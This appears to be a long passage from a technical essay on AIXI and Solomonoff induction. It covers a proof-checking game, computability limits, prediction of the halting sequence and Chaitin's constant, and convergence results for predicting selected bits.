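Suppose AIXI has played many rounds with small numbers, and programs that give rewards by the true rule now have 99% of the weight. The screen displays 1591 for the first time. AIXI's formula compares all 177,156 strings of at most five symbols, including the empty one, by calculating the reward every remaining program would give for each. The programs with the true rule do the multiplication themselves and reward exactly two strings, "37×43" and "43×37". Each of these has an expected reward of at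 least 0.99, and every other string has at most 0.01. If we consider only the current round, AIXI types one of the two.

AIXI learned the checker's rule from the rounds with small numbers, then used it in planning to find that 1591 is 37 × 43. It needed no earlier experience with any of these three numbers.

The same approach works for proofs in general. Suppose the screen displays a statement in a formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, and the agent types a string of at most $L$ symbols. The checker goes through the string line by line and gives a reward of 1 if every line follows from earlier lines or axioms and the last line is the statement. Checking a proof this way is faster than finding one. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel described the underlying problem of deciding, for a given statement and number $n$, whether the statement has a proof of at most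 $n$ symbols. Aaronson explains that a program can do this by trying every string of that length, but that for $n = 1000$ the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the program finished.

A limit of 10,000 bits allows about 1,250 characters of plain text, less than a page. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ strings of exactly this length, or about $2 \times 10^{3010}$, and about twice as many including shorter ones. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process can involve more than about $10^{122}$ bits, so no physical computer could even list the strings. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over all of them, provided its horizon extends to the reward at the end. If one of the strings is a proof, AIXI types it or another string that earns the same reward.

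### Learning the checker's rule

AIXI still has to learn how the checker works, which could take a while. If the shortest description of the checker has 20,000 bits, the $k\ln 2$ bound allows a total prediction error of almost 14,000. Hutter notes that extra knowledge in the first percept can reduce this greatly, because the bound then depends only on the information still missing. For example, if the first percept is the checker's source code and another 100 bits are enough to specify that this code determines the rewards, the bound falls to about 69.

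These bounds apply only to the percepts AIXI receives. An agent that types at random will almost never find a valid proof, so all its rewards will be zero, and the short hypothesis "typing never produces a reward" will predict them perfectly. AIXI might then give up on typing, as it did on the second button.

Showing the agent examples makes this less likely. Hutter argues that AIXI can learn from examples even though nobody designed it to. Suppose a teacher shows it many statements with their proofs, and occasionally shows a statement alone and rewards the agent for supplying the proof. To predict the examples well, AIXI needs programs that contain the relation between statements and proofs, and it acquires these whether or not the examples come with rewards. It then needs the rewards only to learn to answer questions by using the relation, which takes a small, fixed amount of information.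 Without examples, it would have to learn the whole relation from the rewards. Hutter presents this as a plausible argument, not a theorem.

### When no short proof exists

Now suppose the agent can also press a "pass" key, which always gives a reward of 0.1. If AIXI gives the true checker 99% of the weight and no string within the limit is a proof, every string has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI passes. If there is a proof within the limit, typing it has an expected reward of at least 0.99, so AIXI types it. An observer can therefore tell from AIXI's choice whether the statement has a proof of at most $L$ symbols.

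This doesn't settle whether the statement is true. In the first game, with a limit of four symbols, AIXI would pass on 1591 even though it is composite, because the largest product it could type is 9 × 99 = 891. A large enough limit would settle this kind of statement, because any composite four-digit number can be written as a product of two smaller numbers in six symbols or fewer, including the multiplication sign. If no string of that length works, the number is prime.

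In general, if AIXI passes on a statement, the statement may be false, it may have only proofs longer than the limit $L$, or the axioms may neither prove nor refute it. AIXI can play a second round with the negation, but it may pass on that too. Raising $L$ helps only if a proof exists, and no program can calculate for every statement how high $L$ would have to be, for reasons connected with the halting problem.

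### A human at the same game

A mathematician could play against the same checker, with the same manual and examples. If she finds a proof within the limit, her string is one of those that AIXI compares, so AIXI gets at least as much reward in that round once it has learned the rule. If there is no short proof, she will rarely be able to tell. Unless she has refuted the statement, she has to guess when to stop searching and press "pass". She might also convince herself that the statement is true by an argument that needs an additional axiom. This could be a real discovery, but the checker won't reward it.

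Any advantage she has would have to be in speed. Aaronson sees no reason to believe that humans can quickly solve all problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. If they could, they should also be able to factor enormous numbers, and computers are better at that. He thinks it more likely that people are good at special cases with a pattern. People see at once that 1,001 pigeons don't fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon each, whereas the general-purpose solvers he describes would try placements for an exponential number of steps.

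People have lost much of their advantage in speed since 2011. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. But even a large human advantage in speed would make no difference against AIXI.

Aaronson has a more general argument against looking for a computability barrier in bounded tasks. If a conversation has a maximum length, it can go in only finitely many ways, so a finite table could list the best reply at every point. The table would be far too large to build, but it is computable. The same holds for the proof game with a fixed limit and a fixed number of rounds. Anyone who thinks humans can do something in such a game that no program can has to argue from limits on time, memory or program size.

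### Hutter's other problem classes

Hutter formulates four classes of problems as special cases of AIXI's task: learning from examples, sequence prediction, strategic games and function minimisation. He uses them to support his claim that AIXI is universal, though he proves less about AIXI itself than one might expect.

In sequence prediction, the agent guesses the next bit and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Hutter could prove only a much weaker result for AIXI than the one known for Solomonoff's predictor, though one would expect AIXI to do as well. An agent that maximizes only the next reward makes at most on the order of $2^K$ wrong guesses, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. For $K = 100$, this bound is about $10^{30}$, compared with 138 for the predictor. The bounds differ because the proof for the agent guarantees only that each wrong guess eliminates at least one program,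 while each of the predictor's errors removes at least half of the remaining weight. Hutter suspected that the agent's true number of wrong guesses grows in proportion to $K$, but in his 2012 survey he still described the rigorous results as weak and limited.

For games such as chess, the environment is a perfect opponent and a teacher who announces only the final result. Hutter shows that an agent that already knows this environment plays perfectly if its horizon covers the whole game. AIXI has to learn the rules over many games, and Hutter informally describes how it might do so. At first it makes illegal moves and loses. It learns which moves are legal and which positions lead to defeat, and it begins to take longer to lose. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent is good. From then on, it beats every grandmaster. A human who had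 just discovered the aim of chess would still be a beginner, but AIXI can play this well immediately because it is logically omniscient.

Function minimisation problems place very different demands on an agent. One of Hutter's examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of towns. An agent that knows the distances gives the best route at its first attempt. Hutter concedes that this contributes nothing to solving the problem in practice and calls it "overkill" to reduce such simple problems to AIXI. Another example is finding paintings that a particular person likes. Nobody can compute the person's taste, so the agent has to show the person paintings and observe the reactions.

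As with the two buttons, an agent that looks only one step ahead may never try an option whose benefit comes later. Hutter reports a proof that a universal agent designed for minimisation tests every option if there are finitely many and its horizon is long enough. In the travelling salesman problem, the agent doesn't need to experiment because it can calculate the length of each route.

Logical reasoning isn't on Hutter's list of classes. He treats deduction as a limiting case of induction, where probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1, and he expects AIXI to solve problems only as a way of getting reward. The proof game partly fits this view. AIXI produces valid proofs although its formula contains no rules of inference, because the checker contains the rules and the maximisation does the searching. But this probably isn't the emergence of logic that Hutter hoped to show, because AIXI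 would do equally well if the checker accepted strings by an arbitrary rule unrelated to truth.

### Does unlimited computation explain anything?

An obvious objection is that we have assumed the result. An agent that can compare $10^{3010}$ strings will find any proof among them, but this doesn't show how to find one in a reasonable time. Some researchers go further and make limited resources part of the definition of intelligence. Pei Wang defines it as the ability to adapt to one's environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) adopts Wang's assumption and treats cognition as a by-product of allocating resources to elementary tasks. Under Wang's definition, AIXI needs no intelligence to play the proof game, because its computing resources are unlimited.

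Shane Legg and Hutter reply in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that adding such limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent has them anyway. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency is an important research aim but want to measure it separately.

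Their own measure gives an agent with policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in the computable environment $\mu$, and simpler environments count for more. AIXI maximises this kind of average, so Genewein and colleagues call it the upper bound of the measure by definition. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) disputes that this is an objective bound on intelligence. It cites Leike and Hutter's point that the score depends on the choice of universal machine, and that AIXI comes out on top if it uses the same machine as the measure. This is a good objection to calling AIXI the most intelligent agent without qualification. For the proof game it matters less. The choice of machine affects how readily AIXI learns the checker's rule, and a dogmatic prior could stop it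 from ever typing a proof, but once AIXI is confident of the rule, the comparison of strings gives the same result on every machine.

In *unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the history of chess to defend the study of agents with unlimited computing power. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the moves don't follow from one another with necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching all possible continuations. The computer Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later, but Shannon had already cleared up Poe's confusion about what kind of work the machine had to do. Yudkowsky thinks that Hutter did something similar for agents. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *AIXI* compares the agent to a perfect rolling sphere, an unrealistic case that one has to understand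 before turning to more complicated ones.

Yudkowsky also warns that an unbounded solution can remove the difficulty one wanted to understand. By this standard, I think AIXI is a poor model of mathematical discovery, where the difficulty is finding a proof without trying every possibility.

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) therefore sets the larger goal of a decision theory that takes the costs of reasoning into account. AIXI works better as a model of learning. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power makes it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, and Leike and Hutter add the example of babysitting a nephew. When driving or babysitting, the agent doesn't know the rules of its environment, and no amount of computing can replace the missing observations.

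Leike and Hutter hold that a useful ideal has to be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it and it can't guide practical research. They prove that AIXI fails this condition by default. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same expected reward, as "37×43" and "43×37" do, and ever better approximations may never confirm such a tie. They therefore construct a limit computable version that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the proof game, this version would type the same proofs, because the gap between 0.99 and 0.01 is much larger than any reasonable margin.

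## Questions no program can settle

In the proof game, a finite search settles every question that affects the reward, but no program settles the halting problem in all cases. If somebody reveals the answers to the halting problem one at a time, $M$ still does far better than random guessing, even though AIXI's hypotheses are all programs.

### Predicting which programs halt

If all programs are numbered in a fixed order, a screen could show one digit for each program in turn, 1 if it halts and 0 if it runs for ever. Before each digit appears, a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Its *log loss* for that digit is $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the digit that appears. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.9 gives about 0.15 bits, and 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. A predictor that treats the digits as fair coin flips has a total loss of 1,000,000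 bits on the first million digits.

The bound for computable sequences does not help here, because no program prints the whole list. But every finite part of the list has a short description. Let $\chi_{1:n}$ be the string of the first $n$ digits, and let $k$ be the number of 1s in it. Anyone who knows $n$ and $k$ can compute the string by running the first $n$ programs side by side until $k$ of them have stopped, since the others will never stop. Suppose $n=4$ and $k=2$, and programs 1 and 3 are the first two to stop. Then the string is 1010. With the wrong value $k=1$, the procedure would print too few 1s, and with $k=3$ it would run forever.

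In binary, $n$ and $k$ take about $\log_2 n$ bits each, so the string's complexity is at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant $c$ for the instructions. A program of this length contributes to $M(\chi_{1:n})$. And since $M$'s successive probabilities multiply to $M(\chi_{1:n})$, its total log loss obeys

$$-\log_2 M(\chi_{1:n}) \;\leq\; 2\log_2 n + \text{lower-order terms} + c.$$

This works even if nobody knows $k$, because the mixture contains a program for every value of $k$ and the digits on the screen rule out the wrong ones.

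For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the two numbers take 20 bits each, or 40 together. The lower-order terms arise because the machine needs a way to separate $n$ from $k$. One code in Bédard's lecture notes writes 1,000,000 in 28 bits, including the bits that give its length. Since $n$ determines how many bits $k$ needs, $k$ still takes 20, and the total is 48 bits plus $c$. The constant $c$ depends on the universal machine and might be a few hundred bits, but it is the same for a trillion digits as for a million.

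We can do better still, because $M(x)$ counts every program whose output starts with $x$, including those with longer outputs. A proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses this to round $n$ up to a power of two, here $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. The exponent 20 takes 9 bits in a simpler code of Bédard's, and the number of halting programs takes 21, for a total of 30 bits plus $c$. For the first trillion programs, the same calculation gives 52 bits plus $c$. Each time $M$ gives the true digit a probability below one half, it loses more than 1 bit, so this happens at most $30 + c$ times in the first million digits.

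### Barzdins's lemma

J. Barzdins published the underlying lemma in 1968. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states it for every *recursively enumerable* set, meaning a set whose members a program can list in some order. If $n$ is already known, describing the first $n$ yes-or-no answers about membership in such a set takes at most $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant.

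The halting programs form such a set, and so do the statements that follow from the standard axioms of set theory, because a program can list all proofs. Suppose the screen shows whether each statement of set theory, from the shortest upwards, follows from the axioms. $M$'s total loss again grows only logarithmically, although no program can decide in general which statements are provable.

Kummer, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, settled an open question by proving that $2\log_2 n$ is the best possible in general if the program has to stop after exactly $n$ answers. $M$ avoids the second $\log_2 n$ only because its programs may keep printing after the $n$th answer. It can't avoid the first on every set, since Kummer also reports Barzdins's result that, for some sets, the answers take at least $\log_2 n$ bits even when $n$ is given.

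### Can a computable predictor keep up?

The short programs in the argument can take extremely long to run. Given the right $k$, such a program has to wait for the slowest halting program among the first $n$ to finish. No computable function of $n$ bounds that wait, since such a bound would solve the halting problem.

A second part of the lemma, which Daylight and colleagues describe as hard to prove, turns this into a lower bound. Let $C^t(\chi_{1:n}\mid n)$ be the length of the shortest program that, given $n$, prints the first $n$ answers within $t(n)$ steps. There is a recursively enumerable set such that, for every computable time limit $t$,

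$$C^t(\chi_{1:n}\mid n) \;\geq\; c_t\,n \quad\text{for all } n,$$

where $c_t$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the time limit.

This applies to prediction because a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a predictor loses $L$ bits on a string, one can compress the string to about $L$ bits and restore it by running the predictor again. When the predictor is computable, restoring the string takes a computable amount of time, so $L$ has to grow in proportion to $n$. If a predictor's constant of proportionality were 0.01, it would lose about 10,000 bits or more on the first million answers, while $M$ would lose 30 bits plus its own additive constant. More computing time can shrink the constant of proportionality, but never to zero.

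The same kind of gap exists for computable sequences if we fix the time limit first. For any computable time limit, Daylight and colleagues construct a computable sequence for which every program that prints the first $n$ digits within that limit has at least $n/4 - \log_2 n$ bits. For a million digits that is about 249,980 bits, whereas $M$'s loss on the whole infinite sequence is finite.

Ordinary computers can still predict halting better than coin guessing does. A forecaster who knew only that 10% of the programs halt would lose about 469,000 bits on a million of them, compared with a million bits for coin guessing. However, the share of programs that halt need not be stable. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) examines how well programs can do on most cases, and finds that on the machines it studies, the share of halting programs of a given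 length does not approach a limit as the length increases. It also describes a setting in which a program answers without error for nearly all programs of certain lengths and gives no answer for the rest.

### What the logarithmic bound leaves open

$M$ learns from the screen. If somebody switched the screen off after the first thousand digits, $M$ would get no further evidence, and the bound would guarantee nothing about the programs after that.

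The errors also need not stop. If $M$'s total loss stayed bounded, $M$ would give the infinite list a positive probability, and only computable sequences have one. So the total grows without limit, unlike the total for the digits of π. The average loss per question still falls towards zero, but $M$ could be badly wrong about any single question without changing this. One such question concerns the program that looks for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors.

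And no known physical process could run the screen. A real computer could run all programs side by side and print the number of each one when it stops. $M$ would learn that printout easily, since a program generates it, but the printout never contains a "no". The screen has to show a definite 0 for program 17 before it goes on to program 18, and to do this for every program it would have to violate the physical Church–Turing thesis. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggests that if somebody did build such a device, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. (Whether a person could have good reason to trust the device is a separate matter.)

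So the screen is not a physically realisable task. It matters here because it rules out the tempting explanation that humans have an advantage because a mixture of programs cannot detect anything that no program can compute.

### Chaitin's constant

The same information can also arrive in a form that $M$ cannot exploit. When a universal machine whose programs mark their own end is fed coin flips, the probability that it eventually halts is Chaitin's constant, Ω (*m-sophistication*, 2010). Each halting program of length $\ell$ contributes $2^{-\ell}$ to Ω.

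The first digits of Ω determine whether many programs halt. Suppose we know that Ω starts with 0.101 in binary, so it is at least 0.625 and less than 0.75. We run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that halt until the total reaches 0.625. Any program of up to three bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would add at least 0.125 and push the total to 0.75 or more. In the same way, the first 20 digits of Ω, plus a constant number of further digits, determine which of the 1,048,575 programs shorter than 20 bits halt.

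In the other direction, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* shows that a suitable list of halting answers is enough to compute Ω. The list spreads its information very thinly, with at most about $\log_2 n$ bits in the first $n$ answers. In Ω there is no such redundancy, and its digits are *algorithmically random*. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a test for this in terms of $M$ itself. For fair coin flips, a sequence is random if and only if there is a constant $c$ such that

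$$M(x_{1:n}) \;\leq\; c\,2^{-n} \quad\text{for all } n.$$

Someone who treats the digits as coin flips gives the first $n$ of them probability $2^{-n}$. $M$'s total advantage over that person therefore never exceeds $\log_2 c$ bits. If $c$ were 1,024, $M$ could be at most 10 bits ahead, even after a trillion digits.

Taken together, the probabilities that $M$ assigns to the digits of Chaitin's constant, Ω, are hardly better than a coin's. People in online discussions sometimes claim that Solomonoff induction can predict Ω. They argue that $M$ amounts to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells us whether any given program halts, and that such a device makes it possible to compute Ω. Anyone who could read off the exact values of $M$ could indeed solve the halting problem and compute Ω from the answers, but Solomonoff induction uses $M$'s probabilities directly as its predictions and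 doesn't perform this calculation.

How well $M$ predicts a sequence depends on how fast the probability it gives the first $n$ digits falls as $n$ grows. For the infinite halting list, this probability falls only a little faster than $1/n$. For Ω, it falls at least as fast as $2^{-n}$, up to a constant factor. A common reply to the claim is that $M$ gives Ω probability zero because all its hypotheses are computable. The conclusion is correct but doesn't settle the matter, since $M$ also gives the halting list probability zero and still predicts it well.

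$M$ can have a bounded advantage without always assigning probability one half. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) shows that, for one choice of $M$, there are a computable probability law and a sequence random under that law on which $M$'s squared errors have an infinite sum. So $M$ can keep deviating from the correct probabilities along a random sequence, even though its gains and losses never add up to more than a constant.

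The contrast between the two sequences carries over to mathematics in general. Imagine that the screen now shows which statements of arithmetic are *true*, again starting with the shortest. One can write "digit $i$ of Ω is 1" as a statement of arithmetic, and since $i$ takes only about $\log_2 i$ symbols to write, these statements make up a small but fixed fraction of the list. $M$ can't predict them, so its total loss grows in proportion to $n$. If the screen instead shows which statements the axioms prove, $M$ can learn to predict the answers with a total loss that grows only like $\log_2 n$.

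### What it would take to run M

So far we have treated $M$'s probabilities as given. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, work out how uncomputable these probabilities are. They use the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks questions by how many nested, unlimited searches are needed to state them. "Does this program halt?" takes one search, for a step at which the program stops. "Does this program go on printing forever?" takes two, because for every number of symbols there must be a step by which the program has printed that many. An ordinary computer's guesses can eventually settle on the right answer to any question of the first kind, but no method can achieve this for every question of the second kind.

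$M(x)$ is lower semicomputable, but the predictions $M(xa)/M(x)$ are only limit computable, because no program can approximate them from below or from above. A provisional forecast of 70% may end up at 95% or at 20%, with no error bar to show how far it could move.

Leike and Hutter take a short proof of the first half of this from Sterkenburg. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. We could then search for a continuation of the data after which $M$ gives symbol $a$ a probability of at least one half, add this continuation, follow it with the other symbol $b$, and repeat. The search always succeeds, because after enough $a$'s in a row, $M$'s probability for another $a$ reaches one half. The resulting sequence is computable, so the probability $M$ gives to the actual next symbol must approach one. This contradicts the construction, in which that probability is at most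 one half infinitely often.

There are two ways to repair the probability that $M$ loses to programs that stop printing. The first is to rescale the probabilities of the two continuations at each step so that they sum to one, which keeps the predictions limit computable. The second is to exclude every program that doesn't print for ever, which looks more natural if we believe that the data will never end. But Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the resulting mixture isn't even limit computable, because computing it would require knowing which programs print for ever. Keeping the unfinished programs is therefore the better choice for approximating $M$.

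### What it would take to run AIXI

AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove this in their earlier paper by assuming that AIXI's policy is computable and building an environment from it. The environment gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever after it first deviates. Since this environment would also be computable, it would have some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of the value of following its policy would approach zero and eventually fall below $w$. But AIXI would value deviating at no less than $w$, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it follows its policy.

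Exactly how incomputable AIXI is depends on how its formula treats environments that end. Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then no further reward forever, the formula picks the second. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, even an approximately optimal policy under this formula is not limit computable, so a computer trying to calculate it could keep changing its choice of action forever.

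Under a corrected formula that counts every reward the agent actually receives, AIXI can be shown to lie at most one level above the limit computable functions. The possible extra level comes from exact ties between actions. An environment has been constructed in which no program can resolve these ties in the limit, but this does not prove that AIXI's own mixture produces such ties.

The limit computable version of AIXI, which accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best, uses this corrected formula. If someone ran it, the program's choice of action would eventually stop changing, but nothing would show when it had. If the agent has to press a button by noon, it presses the one the program has selected at noon, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how good that choice is. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends the approach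 to BayesExp, the agent with extra exploration, and obtains a version that is both limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal but has the same drawback.

For some universal machines, nothing better is possible. Leike and Hutter give half the weight in a mixture to an environment that first shows the agent an encoded number $n$ and then offers two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The second gives a reward of 1 forever if program $n$ halts, and otherwise the agent receives no further percepts. The values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of the optimum takes the second action exactly when program $n$ halts.

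This agent acts as if it knew the answer to every halting question, though no earlier reward or observation has taught it any of them. This follows from the definition of the mixture, which gives no weight to a percept that a program will never print. To show the answers on the screen, by contrast, a program has to print a 0 on time for each program that doesn't halt. The idealised agent can therefore take perfect account of a reward that arrives only if a program halts, but it has to learn from experience when the environment announces that a program doesn't. One could build a machine that behaves like the second action by running program $n$ before it pays. While waiting, a person who pressed that button would lose time in which the other button would have paid, whereas the formal agent's clock stops until the next percept.

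### Approximations that need not agree

Solomonoff's method faces two objections. The first is that $M$ depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders can answer that all versions of $M$ dominate one another, so their predictions almost surely converge given enough data. The second is that $M$ is not computable, and the usual answer is to use computable approximations. But these approximations need not converge with one another, so defenders who rely on them can't use convergence to answer the first objection.

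Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* points out that randomising the guesses doesn't help, because the predictor still does only about as well as chance on some computable sequence. Two approximations to $M$ will generally fail on different sequences, and one may be able to learn a sequence to which the other gives probability zero.

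Suppose one predictor gives half its weight to the hypothesis that the data are the binary digits of π and half to the hypothesis that they are coin flips, while a second predictor considers only coin flips. If the data are the digits of π, the first predictor's odds for π are over a million to one after 20 digits, but the second still assigns probability one half to each next digit, and always will. More evidence increases their disagreement. By a general theorem, if one learner gives positive probability to something that another has ruled out, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

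Approximations to $M$ with different time limits are in much the same position. Suppose one uses only programs that print digit $t$ within $t^2$ steps, and another allows $t^3$ steps. The second can learn rules that the first may never distinguish from noise.

Approximations of $M$ would converge if all acceptable ones had to share the same blind spots, but only because certain computable sequences had been ruled out in advance, and $M$ was meant to avoid such assumptions. One could also treat the approximation as merely a tool for reporting probabilities that come from $M$, but it is doubtful whether a physical agent can have an incomputable prior in any sense beyond the computations it carries out.

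A more promising idea is to keep improving the approximation while using it, since $M$'s predictions are limit computable. Sterkenburg asks what this would look like in practice. The user has to decide at each step when to stop calculating and make a forecast. If a computable procedure makes these decisions, the whole arrangement is just another computable predictor, and it is no longer universal. Nor can we escape by taking the limit-computable predictors as the class to be covered, because the same diagonal argument, now with access to a halting oracle, shows that none of them is best in that class. (Related limits apply to probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic.)

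The dilemma seems to refute the claim that a computable version of $M$ could be a universal and objective standard for learning, but it is less damaging to the practical use of approximations. Producing the sequence that defeats a predictor generally requires running the predictor and then doing a little more computation, so the source of the data needs more computing power than the learner. Two approximations with generous time limits can still agree on all data from processes that need less computation than they do.

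### The same limits for people

A person can't run $M$ either. If the bold version of the physical Church–Turing thesis holds, some program with access to random bits reproduces how a given mathematician would forecast, including her changes of method, consultations with colleagues and moments of inspiration. The diagonal argument then applies to her too. A machine that simulated her and always showed the digit she thought less likely would keep her at or below chance for as long as she played. Like two programs, two people who start with different assumptions need not converge.

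The incomputability of $M$ gives people no advantage over computable agents, and they are at a disadvantage against $M$ itself. By dominance, $M$'s total loss on any sequence, including the halting list and Ω, exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits. A mathematician may recognise program 17 as a search for a counterexample to a theorem she has proved, and be certain of the answer before it appears on the screen. Such insights reduce her loss, but her total lead over $M$ can never exceed that fixed number of bits.

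The constant, roughly the number of bits needed to describe her way of forecasting, might be very large. If it were $10^{15}$ bits, the guarantee alone would allow $M$ to trail her for longer than any real contest could last. On the halting list, the separate bound of about $\log_2 n$ bits is much stronger, so she could gain little over $M$.

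## Rules that govern only part of what is observed

Dominance limits $M$'s total loss on a stream of data, but not how that loss is spread over the stream. This matters for mathematics because answers to mathematical questions may arrive among data that follow no rule. Suppose a screen shows a number that somebody else has chosen, then a single bit, 1 if the number is prime and 0 if not, then another number, and so on. A short program can compute every answer, even though there may be no program that predicts which numbers will be shown. Can $M$ still learn to predict the answers?

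### Why the convergence theorem doesn't apply

Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that one computable law generates the entire stream, including the questions. A program that tests for primality becomes a hypothesis about such a stream only when we combine it with a guess about which numbers will come next.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) study the simplest case, in which the odd bits can be anything and every even bit copies the odd bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00. They remark that any child would quickly learn the pattern.

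A computable predictor can treat the odd bits as coin flips and copy them to get the even bits. On 1,000 pairs it loses 1,000 bits, all on the odd positions, so by dominance $M$ loses at most 1,000 bits plus a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concludes from bounds like this that $M$ performs well in an incomputable environment if any computable predictor does. But the bound limits only the total loss. If $M$ predicts the odd bits better than chance and loses only 900 bits on them, the bound allows another 100 bits of loss on the copies, which a child would get right. Such losses could continue forever only if the odd bits follow no computable law, because the theorem covers the whole stream when they are coin flips or follow any other computable law.

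AIXI can face the same problem. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) discusses a formula for AIXI in which the programs have to output the observations as well as the rewards, so they have to predict a teacher's questions too. If AIXI only watches a screen and always takes the same action, its mixture over percepts is a version of $M$, so the theorems about $M$ apply directly.

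### Copied bits and lost probability

Hutter raised the question of copied bits in 2004, and it resisted experts for six years. The answer depends on a detail that rarely matters elsewhere, namely the probability that $M$ loses to programs that stop printing. Rescaling the next-bit probabilities to add up to one, or *normalisation*, removes this loss:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

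Suppose the stream so far is 00110, so the next bit has to be 0. For illustration, let $M(00110)$ be 0.0100, $M(001100)$ 0.0054 and $M(001101)$ 0.0006. The remaining 0.0040 belongs to programs that print 00110 and nothing more. Without normalisation, $M$ gives the correct bit a probability of 54% and the wrong one 6%. Normalisation divides by 0.0060 instead of 0.0100, which raises the probabilities to 90% and 10% but leaves the odds at 9 to 1.

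Lattimore and colleagues prove that normalised $M$'s probability for the copied bit converges to 1, whatever the odd bits are. For unnormalised $M$, they construct a sequence on which this probability does not converge to 1.

The construction starts with a string after which $M$ gives almost no probability to any further bit. For a given number $n$, an algorithm builds this string by starting from the empty string and approximating $M$ from below. Whenever its estimate for one of the two possible continuations exceeds $2^{-n}$, it appends the other bit. Each step discards more than $2^{-n}$ of the probability, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps. When they end, neither continuation of the final string $z$ has a probability above $2^{-n}$. But $z$ itself is quite probable, because a program that contains $n$ can run this algorithm and print the bits as it goes. That program prints $z$ and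 then runs forever without printing another bit. Since $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits to write down, $M(z)$ is at least about $1/n^2$. For $n = 30$, this is 1/900, while the two continuations together have a probability of at most about two billionths. Up to a constant factor, $M$ therefore gives a probability of less than two millionths to any further bit appearing after $z$.

Lattimore and colleagues join such pieces for increasing $n$ and then double every bit. On the resulting sequence, $M$ keeps assigning a substantial probability to the sequence ending just before a copied bit.

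The failure is mild. $M$'s probability for the correct copy never falls below some fixed positive number. Normalisation doesn't change the odds in its favour, so they still grow without limit. An agent rewarded for naming the next bit correctly would eventually always do so, even with unnormalised $M$.

### Why normalisation is enough

The proof for normalised $M$ uses the programs that print a wrong copy. Each makes its first mistake at a definite point, and cutting off its output there gives a program that prints one finite string and stops. The programs that print exactly $x$ and then stop have a total weight of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K$ counts only programs that mark their own end. $M(x)$ also includes every program that prints $x$ and then continues. The wrong answer's share is therefore at most about $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$, which tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

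The theorem holds for any computable rule that, given the stream so far, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. In a slightly stronger version, the rule has to return a result only for histories that actually occur. This version applies when the screen shows one program after another, chosen in any way from those that print at least one bit, and follows each with the first bit it prints. Normalised $M$ learns to predict these bits, however long the programs take to run. This covers a good deal of mathematics, because any yes-or-no question that a known computation is certain to settle can be shown in this form.

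The halting problem is different because a rule can run each program it is shown and predict 1 if the program halts, but if the program never halts, the rule never returns anything, not even a refusal to predict. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules but leave the question open. The logarithmic bound for the halting list doesn't settle it, because that bound is for a screen that goes through the programs in a fixed order.

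### How fast the errors shrink

The 2011 proof has a gap because it takes the fact about the ratio $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$ from a private communication. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (20 November 2026), Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that they could not find a public version. They prove a stronger fact about the ratio and obtain the first rates of convergence.

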